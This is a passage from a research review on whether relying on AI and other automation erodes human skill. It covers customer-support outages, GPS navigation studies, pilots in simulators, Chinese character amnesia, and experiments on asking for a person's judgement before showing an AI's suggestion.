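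The AI sometimes stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. These outages were unplanned tests of how well support agents worked without AI.

During outages, the agents' chats were roughly 15% to 25% shorter than before they had ever used the AI. If they had become dependent on its suggestions, their chats should have become longer. The improvement also grew with experience of the AI. Agents who lost it after one month were not much faster than before they had it, while those who lost it after three months clearly were. One would expect this pattern if the agents were learning from the suggestions, which were in effect worked examples, and from customers' reactions, which came within moments.

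The improvement appeared only among agents who had often followed the suggestions from the start. Those who usually ignored them were no faster during outages than before they had the AI. This also fits the idea that the suggestions taught people something, but the agents chose how often to follow them, and those who followed them often may have been keener to improve.

All of these outage results measure speed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not measure quality during outages because the company's data didn't show whether individual chats solved the customer's problem. An agent can end a chat sooner by finding the answer quickly or by giving a careless one. This matters most for the best agents. When the AI was working, they became slightly faster, but they resolved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. A measure of speed would not have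 shown whether their own judgement had become worse.

The estimates are also imprecise because outages were rare, and the chats during them may have been unusual. Agents seem to have improved more during outages than when they had the AI, when their chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before. This could be because reading suggestions takes time, or because the chats during outages were easier.

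The agents also had plenty of unaided practice, because even on a normal day the AI offered no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats. Like the Polish doctors, they alternated between working with and without help, and there is no sign that this slowed them down. But many of the agents were still learning the job, whereas the doctors had been practising for 28 years on average. The outages are therefore good evidence that AI-first suggestions can teach newer workers to work faster, but they provide very little evidence about whether experts lose skill.

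### Surveys and activity logs

Surveys cover many more occupations, but they record what people believe about themselves. Margondai and colleagues summarise one by Lee and colleagues (2025), who asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. These reports describe how much effort people remember making while they had help. Making less effort might lead to a loss of skill, or it might be a sensible response to an AI that was usually right. Finding out would require giving the same workers a task without AI.

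The 2026 survey found that most US nurses and physicians feared losing skills, but worry is an even less direct measure of performance. People can misjudge even how fast they work. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, mention a randomized trial in which AI made software developers take 19% longer, although they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

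Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. Most said they spent less time on nearly every part of the job, and 82% said they spent less time writing code. They put more of their effort into directing the AI, evaluating its code and correcting its mistakes. Many felt more productive, but their concentration and mental workload tended to get worse.

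If engineers are writing much less code, the disuse theory predicts that they will get worse at it. They may also get better at checking code, because they now do more of that. The survey provides evidence about practice, the supposed cause of skill loss, but not about skill. The questionnaires asked how AI had affected the engineers' skills, but the paper doesn't report the answers, which would also be opinions.

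Activity logs record what developers do, so they don't depend on developers noticing their own habits. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed two years of logs from 800 developers who used JetBrains programming software, half of whom used AI. The logs contained about 152 million actions, such as typing, deleting, pasting and switching windows. AI users wrote substantially more code than non-users but also deleted significantly more. They switched between activities more often and relied more on code from elsewhere. Respondents to a separate survey of 62 developers reported that they had become more productive but noticed little change in their other habits.

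These records show that AI users work differently, and that developers may not notice how their habits are changing. They don't show whether anyone became a worse programmer. A developer might delete more code because the AI's suggestions are poor, because trying out ideas has become easy, or because she has become careless. The developers also chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Above all, the AI users still had their AI, so the logs record the combined work of developer and tool.

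Researchers could use the same kind of data to get closer to measuring skill. They could find hours when the coding assistant was down, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with support agents, and compare how developers performed in those hours after one month of AI use and after twenty. They would also need to know whether the code worked, because counting keystrokes would repeat the main weakness of the customer-support study.

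## Years of use: satellite navigation, autopilots and predictive typing

Chatbots and coding assistants are too new for anyone to have relied on one for 20 years. Drivers have used satellite navigation for about that long, airline pilots have worked with computers that fly and navigate for longer, and many Chinese speakers have typed characters by entering their pronunciation for much of their lives. Studies of these tools come closest to showing the effects of long-term use, although researchers rarely measured people's skills before those people started using the tools.

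### Not learning a route, or losing the ability to navigate

A driver who follows GPS to a friend's house may be unable to find it again on her own, but that doesn't make her a worse navigator. She may not have learned the route, because she didn't need to, and she might still learn the next one with the GPS off. If she had lost some of her skill at navigating, she would find it harder than she once did to learn her way around an unfamiliar town without help.

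Most GPS experiments test only whether people learned a route. In one that Ishikawa and colleagues published in 2008, people walked six routes in a real environment. One group used GPS, another used paper maps, and a third walked each route unaided after an experimenter had guided them along it once. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, report that the GPS users reached their goals as reliably as the others but stopped more often and walked further. They also drew worse maps of the routes and judged the direction of the starting point less accurately than the guided group. That comparison is a little unfair, because the guided group was walking each route for the second time.

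Ishikawa's team had other explanations, according to a digest by the British Psychological Society: the technology was unfamiliar, the screen was often too small to show both the walker's position and the destination, and people looked down at it instead of around them. Most people are familiar with GPS now, but looking at a phone can still distract them from their surroundings.

*Smartphones and Cognition*, a 2017 review, describes an older experiment in which Burnett and Lee had experienced drivers find their way through a simulated neighbourhood. Half could study a map for as long as they wished before setting off, while the other half had 20 seconds with the map and then followed spoken directions. The drivers with spoken directions learned less about the neighbourhood, but they had also had less time to prepare, which may explain some of the difference.

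Miola and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and could pool the results of 18. A negative correlation means that people who used GPS more, or used it during the experiment, did worse.

| Outcome | Correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a particular environment | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Finding the way | +0.07 | −0.28 to +0.41 |

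The first correlation is small, equivalent to a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations between two equal groups. It combines two kinds of studies with different results. In all five studies that compared heavier and lighter GPS users, the heavier users knew less about the environment. But in the six experiments where researchers assigned people to use GPS or not, the GPS group did worse in two, better in two and about the same in two. One would expect this pattern if part of the correlation came from poor navigators choosing to use GPS.

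The result for wayfinding is weak evidence about skill, because eight of the nine experiments behind it tested people while they were using GPS. In the ninth, Fajnerová and colleagues tested people before and after three months of GPS use. Neither their unaided wayfinding nor their ability to judge directions got worse compared with a group that had no GPS. This is the right design for detecting deskilling, but Miola and colleagues rate the experiment's risk of bias as high, and three months is short compared with the decades many people spend driving.

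### Drivers retested after three years

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested whether people who use GPS lose some of their own ability to navigate. They interviewed 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal, and estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use. The drivers then had to learn their way around two virtual mazes without a navigation aid.

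In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with mountains, pyramids and a pond in the background. Drivers saw the paths in pairs and had to learn which path in each pair led to an object. They could remember where the object lay in relation to the landscape, or memorise a response, such as going left on seeing the pyramids. The researchers then rearranged the pairs. Drivers who knew an object's location could still find it, but those who had memorised a response might now take the wrong path. Following GPS directions resembles memorising responses, so Dahmani and Bohbot expected heavy GPS users to do worse with the new pairs.

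Heavy users did slightly worse on the first trial with the new pairs (a correlation of −0.22). In the other maze, they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and drew poorer maps (−0.22). They learned both mazes about as quickly as light users. The evidence for these differences is weaker than it looks because Dahmani and Bohbot used one-sided tests, which check only for harm and so make it easier for a result to be significant. In an ordinary two-sided test of 50 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.28 to be significant, and none of the correlations with lifetime GPS use was that large.

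About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited everyone back. The follow-up was unplanned, many of the participants had been students who had since moved away, and only 13 came. Those who had used GPS for more hours in the meantime tended to show worse changes in performance than lighter users on the second trial with the new pairs (−0.68) and in map drawing (−0.52). But GPS hours had almost no relationship with changes on the first trial (0.05), where heavy users had done worse three years earlier.

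The 13 drivers provide only weak evidence of harm. The confidence interval for the largest correlation runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true relationship could be very strong or very weak. Dahmani and Bohbot calculated 22 correlations for the follow-up. Four would be significant by an ordinary two-sided test, all in the direction of harm, compared with about one expected by chance. Several of the measures overlap, though, so the four results are not independent. The correlations also can't show whether heavy users got worse or light users improved.

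### Do poor navigators use GPS more?

Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use caused the decline, rather than the reverse, because people who had used GPS more didn't rate their own sense of direction as any worse. But these ratings didn't reliably reflect how well people did in the mazes. They weren't significantly related to any score in the second maze, and in the first, people who rated themselves highly did worse with the new pairs (−0.25). Someone with a poor memory for places might therefore use GPS more without rating their sense of direction as poor.

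The same check is even less informative for the follow-up. The confidence interval for the correlation between GPS use and changes in self-rated sense of direction runs from −0.92 to 0.98, so the data are consistent with almost any correlation.

In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) studied 249 students. Those who rated their sense of direction as poorer used GPS more for turn-by-turn directions (a correlation of −0.46). Sense of direction was much more weakly correlated with using GPS to look over the whole route before leaving (−0.19). The researchers also had 61 of the students learn the layout of a virtual campus. Students who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (−0.34). Performance was less strongly correlated with turn-by-turn use (−0.23), a result that could be due to chance, and was not correlated with route planning (0.01).

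These results could mean that following turn-by-turn directions weakens navigation skills, or that people who get lost easily want to be told each turn. Topete and colleagues point out that both could be true, because poor navigators could rely on GPS, practise less and get worse. Students of all abilities used GPS less in places they knew, so even heavy users got some practice.

Studies that measured performance don't agree either. Topete and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Ishikawa found that people who had used in-car navigation more were worse at finding their way, even after allowing for their self-rated sense of direction and their ability to rotate shapes mentally, though the navigation test had only three trials. Dolan (2024), in *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities*, reports newer research in which reliance on GPS had no apparent effect on wayfinding.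 In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, people who used GPS throughout a journey to somewhere new rated their sense of direction lower. Of the mental abilities tested, only memory for the source of information varied with GPS use, and people who used GPS even for everyday trips to familiar places scored about as well as those who never did (90 against 91).

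Poor navigators probably use GPS more, which would explain part of the correlation between GPS use and poor navigation. Whether GPS also makes people worse at navigating is still unknown. The best way to find out would be to randomly assign some regular users to drive without turn-by-turn directions for a year, then test everyone in an unfamiliar place.

### Navigation tools that leave more to the user

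Designers can give people a map, or just show them the direction of their destination, and let them choose the route instead of announcing every turn. In a 2012 experiment by Münzer and colleagues, which Miola and colleagues summarise, people whose device gave them the route made fewer wayfinding errors than people with a map or compass display, but learned less about where the places along the way were in relation to each other.

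*Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding Behavior* describes a similar comparison. One group had a tool that showed the route to the goal, and the other had to plan a route using a paper map. The people with the tool just followed its route, and were worse at recognising scenes from the journey.

An interface may impair learning even if it leaves the decisions to the user. Gardony and colleagues tested a navigation aid that gave people the distance and direction to their destination, so they still had to choose every turn. According to Dahmani and Bohbot, this aid also impaired people's memory of the environment, apparently because it divided their attention.

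Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that GPS directions could include landmarks to draw people's attention back to their surroundings. A driver told to turn left at the church has to look for the church, and may remember it next time. But the device still decides where she turns, so she gets no practice in planning a route.

These interface experiments measured what people remembered about places they had just travelled through. Remembering each journey better might make people better navigators over the years, but to show this, researchers would have to let people use each design for months and then test them somewhere new without it.

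### Airline pilots with the automation off

Pilots offer a clearer case of possible deskilling because they once trained to do by hand what the aircraft now does for them. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, nearly three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and sets each new course. A copilot working with the experimenters followed the pilots' instructions but gave no advice.

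The pilots first flew by hand, both with and without the flight director, a display that shows which control inputs to make. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot and flight director both off. They still mostly flew well. While approaching the airport area, they strayed more than 300 feet from 10% of their assigned altitudes when flying by hand and from 2% on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble breaking off a landing and climbing away, when they missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots.

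The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer. All of them had trained to do this, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 tuned in the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they still knew how to work the equipment. But they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next. Four didn't set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged where to break off the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three went below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no significant errors.

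Casner and colleagues then secretly disabled the system that would normally have warned the pilots of instrument failures, and made instruments fail. Every pilot noticed something was wrong with the altimeter. But five didn't check it against the working altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight did so at least four times. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

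Casner and colleagues conclude that well-learned hand-flying skills last, while mental skills fade unless pilots stay engaged. The experiment alone can't establish this, because it had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had kept navigating by beacon. The mental tasks may also have been harder than the hand-flying tasks, in which case the pilots might have made more errors on them even right after training.

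Older research makes the conclusion more plausible. In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to a good standard, had them stop flying for four months and tested them again. Their manual control held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their other mental skills had deteriorated significantly. Arthur and colleagues found a similar pattern in a broader review. Bainbridge's warning about operators who only watch the machine therefore seems to apply more to mental skills than to manual control.

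Automation also gave the pilots time to think about other things. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked them whether their thoughts were on the flight. Their minds had wandered in 20% of these checks when the flight management computer was navigating and in 5% when they navigated themselves. They could instead have used the spare attention to follow the flight more closely, as the theory of freed attention would predict.

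Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had lost the habit of following what the computer was doing, and that this had weakened their skills. But these pilots may just be less attentive people, who would navigate worse even if they had never used a computer. With 16 pilots, one or two unusual people could also change the correlations a lot.

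### How recently pilots have practised

Other researchers have found more decline in hand-flying skills than Casner and colleagues did. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots, including captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets, fly a simulated landing approach by hand using only the basic instruments. Long-haul crews fly only a few times a month, so they get few chances to land. The researchers conclude that automation erodes fine control of the aircraft, and recommend giving long-haul crews more manual training or letting them switch to short-haul flying more often. *Stirring the Pot*, a related study of how pilots move the controls, also found a relationship between fine control and recent practice, especially among long-haul pilots.

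However, comparing long-haul with short-haul pilots can't isolate the effect of automation. Both use it heavily, and long-haul pilots would get less practice at landing even in an aircraft with no autopilot. The groups may also differ in age, fatigue and the aircraft they fly. The evidence that practice matters is better than the evidence that automation is to blame. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues' *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (2014), an earlier experiment with 57 Airbus pilots, also found that practice and training mattered.

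These results don't necessarily contradict those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors large enough to matter in practice. A pilot can fly less smoothly than she used to and still stay within 300 feet of her altitude. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a less reassuring test, in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five was below the standard for US airline pilot certification. Most had presumably met that standard once, so it serves as a rough baseline. Their confidence supports Macnamara's argument that people may not notice a decline while their work is going well.

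### Typing Chinese by sound

The most popular way to type Chinese is with pinyin, which spells out sounds in Latin letters. To write 棋, the character for "chess", a user types "qi" and picks it from the characters the software offers. She has to recognise it but doesn't have to remember its 12 strokes. Many Chinese speakers now find that they can read a character but can't write it by hand, which researchers call "character amnesia".

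In a survey cited in *A 30-item Test for Assessing Chinese Character Amnesia in Child Handwriters* (Xu, Langsford and colleagues, 2026), 98.8% of 2,517 people said they had experienced character amnesia, and 29.5% said it happened regularly. Tests suggest, however, that it affects most people only occasionally. In *Character amnesia in Chinese handwriting* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), university students forgot how to write a character about 6% of the time. About 42% of the characters tested were forgotten by at least one student. Students had more trouble with characters that were rare or learned later in life.

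Xu and colleagues analysed a dictation test of 800 characters that 40 fifth-graders should already have learned at school. The children marked their own answers as correct, forgotten or not understood, and helpers checked the handwriting. After excluding three children whose marking was unreliable, the researchers found that the children forgot about 4% of the characters on average, and the worst-affected child forgot 13%. There were 360 characters that no child forgot, but the children forgot the hardest one, 靴 ("boot"), in about 42% of attempts.

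These rates don't show that typing is the cause. There are no comparable tests from before computers, and rare characters would be easier to forget with or without them. Language Log's *Character amnesia yet again* describes a Harvard professor who often forgot characters at the blackboard more than half a century ago, though it also says computers have made the problem rampant. *Reassessing the Evidence of Chinese "Character Amnesia"* (2019) argues that most of the evidence used to raise alarm about character amnesia is unreliable or invalid.

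Typing might affect children differently because they are still learning the characters. *China's popular language input system and neurodevelopment of reading* describes a brain-imaging study of children aged 9 to 11. Those who typed in pinyin more often showed weaker activity in three brain regions during reading tasks, and had less grey matter in one of them. These differences don't show that the children read less well. The study also can't show that typing caused the differences, because the children weren't assigned to type, and those who typed more may have differed in other ways, such as how much they read on paper.

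Typing probably makes handwriting worse, because people lose many skills through disuse and adults who type everything rarely write by hand. The size of the effect is unknown. The case is still useful because it shows that people can recognise an answer they can't produce. Pinyin users see thousands of correct characters every day, yet some of them can't write a character they would recognise at once. Similarly, someone who reads and accepts an AI's sentences all day may remain a good judge of prose but find it harder to start from a blank page.

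### Predictive text

Unlike a pinyin keyboard, predictive text suggests words the user hasn't chosen yet. Arnold and colleagues found in 2020 that it changes what people write. This doesn't show that it erodes their skill, because a person might accept a dull phrase from her phone and still be able to think of a better one when the suggestions are off.

The typing studies described above provide no evidence about whether years of autocomplete make people worse at spelling, choosing words or building an argument. They looked at handwriting and reading, and pinyin users still have to compose their own sentences. To find such an effect, researchers would have to follow people who used predictive text and people who didn't for several years, then have both groups write without it, which none of these studies did.

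### How closely these tools resemble AI that reasons and writes

The older tools took over narrower parts of a task than a chatbot can.

| Tool | What it takes over | What the user still does | Closest use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-by-turn GPS | Choosing the route | Driving and watching the road | Following an AI's step-by-step plan |
| Flight management computer | Tracking position and changing course | Entering the route and checking progress | Supervising a coding agent |
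| Pinyin keyboard | Recalling how to write a character | Composing sentences and recognising characters | Accepting a line of code one could have written |

GPS is a limited comparison for AI that reasons. It rarely shows the reasons for a route, so the driver has no worked example to study, whereas a chatbot can explain each step of a solution. That could make AI better for learning than GPS, as it may have been for the customer-support agents who became faster even when working without AI suggestions. But a driver who relies on GPS hands over only the choice of route, while someone who asks a chatbot for a finished report may hand over the research, the argument and the wording. If people lose only the skills they stop practising, as Cash and colleagues expect, the chatbot user could lose more skills than the driver.

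The flying studies apply best to experienced people who supervise AI. A senior programmer who checks an agent's work is like a pilot watching the flight management computer, because both learned to do the job themselves and now have to notice when the machine goes wrong. After years of using agents, she can probably still write a line of code by hand, but keeping track of a large program and diagnosing an unfamiliar fault are more like the tasks the pilots struggled with.

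The comparison is less useful for people who start their careers with AI. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result for hand-flying assumes pilots mastered it at the start, and may not hold if training changes. A programmer who has always worked with an AI agent never mastered programming without one, so the studies of pilots and Montreal drivers can't show how she would manage without it.

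## Asking for the person's answer first: effects on the decision at hand

A human-first interface would give drivers and pilots practice at the part of the task that the machine now does. But most researchers who have tested such interfaces wanted to stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, so their experiments measure how good people's decisions are while they are using the AI.

### How the AI's answer pulls judgement

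People who see an answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Any early number or opinion can cause it. Anchoring may be one cause of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over better evidence or to miss what the machine didn't flag.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

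| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't compare reading with AI to reading without it, so part of each gap reflects help from correct suggestions. Sánchez also warns against applying the figures directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated.

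A newer experiment did include an unaided reading. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed the mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The results appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026 and are reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

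Their eye movements on these images changed only slightly, from 0.47 fixations per second to 0.44. They may have looked much as before and taken the missing mark as reassurance. But when the AI marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared the patient more often than they had alone (39% against 21%). The AI gave each mark a score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, where no mark scored above 35, the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 test cases, so the experiment shows how readers respond to errors, not how often AI misleads them at work.

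Experience may protect people from AI errors better on some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without AI, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

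AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* suggests, as a remedy, that radiologists record their own impression before they see the AI's. It describes an experiment in which investigators secretly shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category.

### Answering, then seeing the AI's answer

Fogliato and colleagues tested this order with their 19 veterinary radiologists. Final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the human-first group. The gap is small partly because most findings were absent and nearly everyone reported them as absent. When the AI had flagged a finding, the AI-first group reported it 71% of the time and the human-first group 65%.

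The cut-off for the red triangle gives a better test of anchoring. Findings that the AI rated at 59% and 60% confidence should look much alike, but only those at 60% or above got a triangle. The AI-first group reported 20% of findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. In the human-first group, the jump was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. Because the human-first group rarely changed a diagnosis after seeing the triangles, most of its jump must reflect differences between the images. The difference between the two jumps, about 13 points, is the effect of seeing the triangle first. The effect was mostly in less urgent findings. For critical findings, the two groups reported nearly the same share of those the AI had flagged (67% and 65%).

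After seeing the AI's findings, the human-first group changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, equal to about 5% of the number on which they had disagreed with the AI. They may have been anchored too, but on their own answers. People find it hard to reverse a decision, and Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people who reversed one felt more regret even though the results were better.

This resistance to the AI's advice made the human-first group less accurate. Judged by the majority vote of 10 to 13 expert radiologists, the AI was right on 94% of findings and the group on 90%. Those figures imply that when the group's final answer differed from the AI's, the AI was right about two-thirds of the time. The experts often disagreed about these images, so some of the advice counted as correct may have been wrong.

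Overall, the human-first group was no more accurate than the AI-first group, which was right on 91% of findings. Among findings on which experts usually agree, the AI-first group did slightly better when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Since the AI was usually right, answering first brought no overall gain. In earlier experiments with laypeople, Green and Chen found that answering first improved predictions slightly, and another team led by Fogliato found no difference.

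Answering first didn't seem to take longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six. A group difference would therefore be hard to detect. The human-first group rated the AI as less useful, perhaps because it mostly confirmed diagnoses they had already made.

People who answer first may also change their minds for poor reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists assessed mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed a grade because the AI drew their attention to something they had missed, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

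### Waiting for the answer, or asking to see it

An interface can also delay the AI's suggestion or hide it behind a button. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared both designs with asking for the person's answer first, in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations. On a quarter of the questions, it misidentified the main source of carbohydrate and so suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

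Two AI-first versions showed the suggestion immediately, and three other versions used cognitive forcing. In the first of these three, people answered, saw the suggestion and could then revise. The second showed a message that the AI was processing the image, then the suggestion after 30 seconds. The third showed the suggestion only if people clicked a button. The table gives the share of questions on which people picked the right ingredient to remove.

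| Questions | No AI | AI-first | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with AI-first versions and 48% of the time with forcing versions. Even with forcing, people did much worse on these questions than those who had no AI.

Forcing also barely changed overall accuracy. If it raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, but by only 1 point overall, it must have lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the rest, where the AI was right. As with the radiologists, people who resisted bad advice also failed to follow some good advice.

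Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. The designs may still differ in how much practice they give. People have to choose something when they answer first, but in the other two designs they can look at their phones during the 30-second wait or click the button as soon as the question appears.

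The paper is well known for finding that people liked the most effective designs least. The evidence for this is mostly that people who trusted and liked their version more did worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation could appear in any design, because people who trust an AI are more likely to follow it. On average, people rated the forcing versions as significantly more complex, but not as more difficult to work with. They were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78 on a five-point scale), but that difference could be due to chance.

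Forcing may mainly help people who enjoy thinking hard, but this depends on the measure. On questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who scored high on a questionnaire about this enjoyment got both the ingredient to remove and its replacement right 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% in the AI-first versions. Low scorers rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient to remove.

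### Giving a reason for each decision

People can click "accept" without thinking, so some designers ask them to explain their decision. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, September 2026) reports a trial in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound. The researchers had designed the other four to be flawed: one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one proposed an irrelevant data source, one drew an illogical conclusion and one recommended an unsuitable structure. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, about half accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and the rest also had to write a brief reason.

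Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while those who only clicked accepted 65%. The first group accepted sound suggestions at least as often (86% against 81%), so this design, unlike the forcing designs in the meal experiment, didn't make people reject more good advice.

Extra clicks alone seem to have made no difference. About 31% of the students who decided on each suggestion separately accepted all eight, compared with 32% in another group that could accept everything at once. Among those who had to give reasons, 16% still accepted everything.

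Many students gave thin reasons, such as "worth adding", and some pasted the same phrase under several suggestions. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. The more common complaint was that it was irrelevant or contradicted their argument, which would also have been a reason to reject a genuine theory. Tao and colleagues point out that students who already know the subject are best able to spot an invention, so asking for reasons could widen the gap between strong and weak students.

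The researchers can't say whether writing the reasons or taking extra time helped. Being asked for a reason may also have hinted that some suggestions were bad. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who gave reasons took a median of about five minutes to decide, and those who only clicked took two. On average, students who gave reasons accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion than those who only clicked. If only one suggestion in eight were flawed, which may be closer to ordinary use, the same effect would prevent one bad acceptance for every four students, and each student would still have to write eight reasons.

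An interface could instead ask users specific questions about the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. After giving a first opinion, some participants had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Others chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

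People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who imagined a step failing. But neither group differed reliably from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of question is better than none. In a further analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of an accurate review, even though its raw accuracy was the highest of any group. The analysis also reverses the tasks' ranking by accuracy, so the model may have been predicting mistakes instead of accurate reviews.

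People's opinions didn't reliably match what worked. They rated the version with both sets of questions as the most helpful, though it didn't reliably reduce their mistakes. In separate interviews, one participant complained that imagining a failed step "interrupted my thought process".

### Combining answers without showing the AI's

If people handle advice badly, an organisation could collect their answers and the AI's separately and combine them with a rule. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested one such rule. A person and an AI judge the same case, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

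The researchers applied the rule to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. They compared the results with the answers people gave when they could see the AI's advice. The rule was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall.

One equation, adapted from theirs, explains why:

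Accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × r + (1 − h) × a × s

Here h is the chance that the person is right before seeing advice, and a is the chance that the AI is right. When the two disagree, r is the chance of rejecting a wrong AI answer and s is the chance of accepting a correct one. People who saw the AI's answers mostly kept their own, so they rejected 80% of wrong AI answers but accepted only 34% of correct ones. Under the rule, the person who settled the disagreement rejected 47% of wrong AI answers and accepted 71% of correct ones.

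Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time. With advice, accuracy is 0.56 + 0.14 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.34, or about 75%. Under the rule, it is 0.56 + 0.14 × 0.47 + 0.24 × 0.71, or about 80%. The rule does better because the AI is right in most disagreements. On cases where the AI was wrong, the rule did about 12 points worse than people with advice, so it would be a poor choice where the AI's errors are the most dangerous.

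The rule also needs an extra person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and some of its advantage may come from that person rather than from hiding the AI's answer. A fairer comparison would also let people who see the advice consult a colleague. Berger and colleagues simulated the rule using answers that people had given alone. In practice, someone who knows that a case is disputed might look at it more carefully.

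The rule was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained AI advice and less accurate in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so asking another person was little better than chance.

### Writing the first draft

In writing, answering first means writing a draft before asking the AI to improve it. *Write the bad first draft yourself* describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues, published in Scientific Reports in March 2026, in which 269 professionals did a short writing task from their own occupation. One group worked without AI, another copied and pasted what the AI wrote, and the third wrote a draft and then used AI to refine it.

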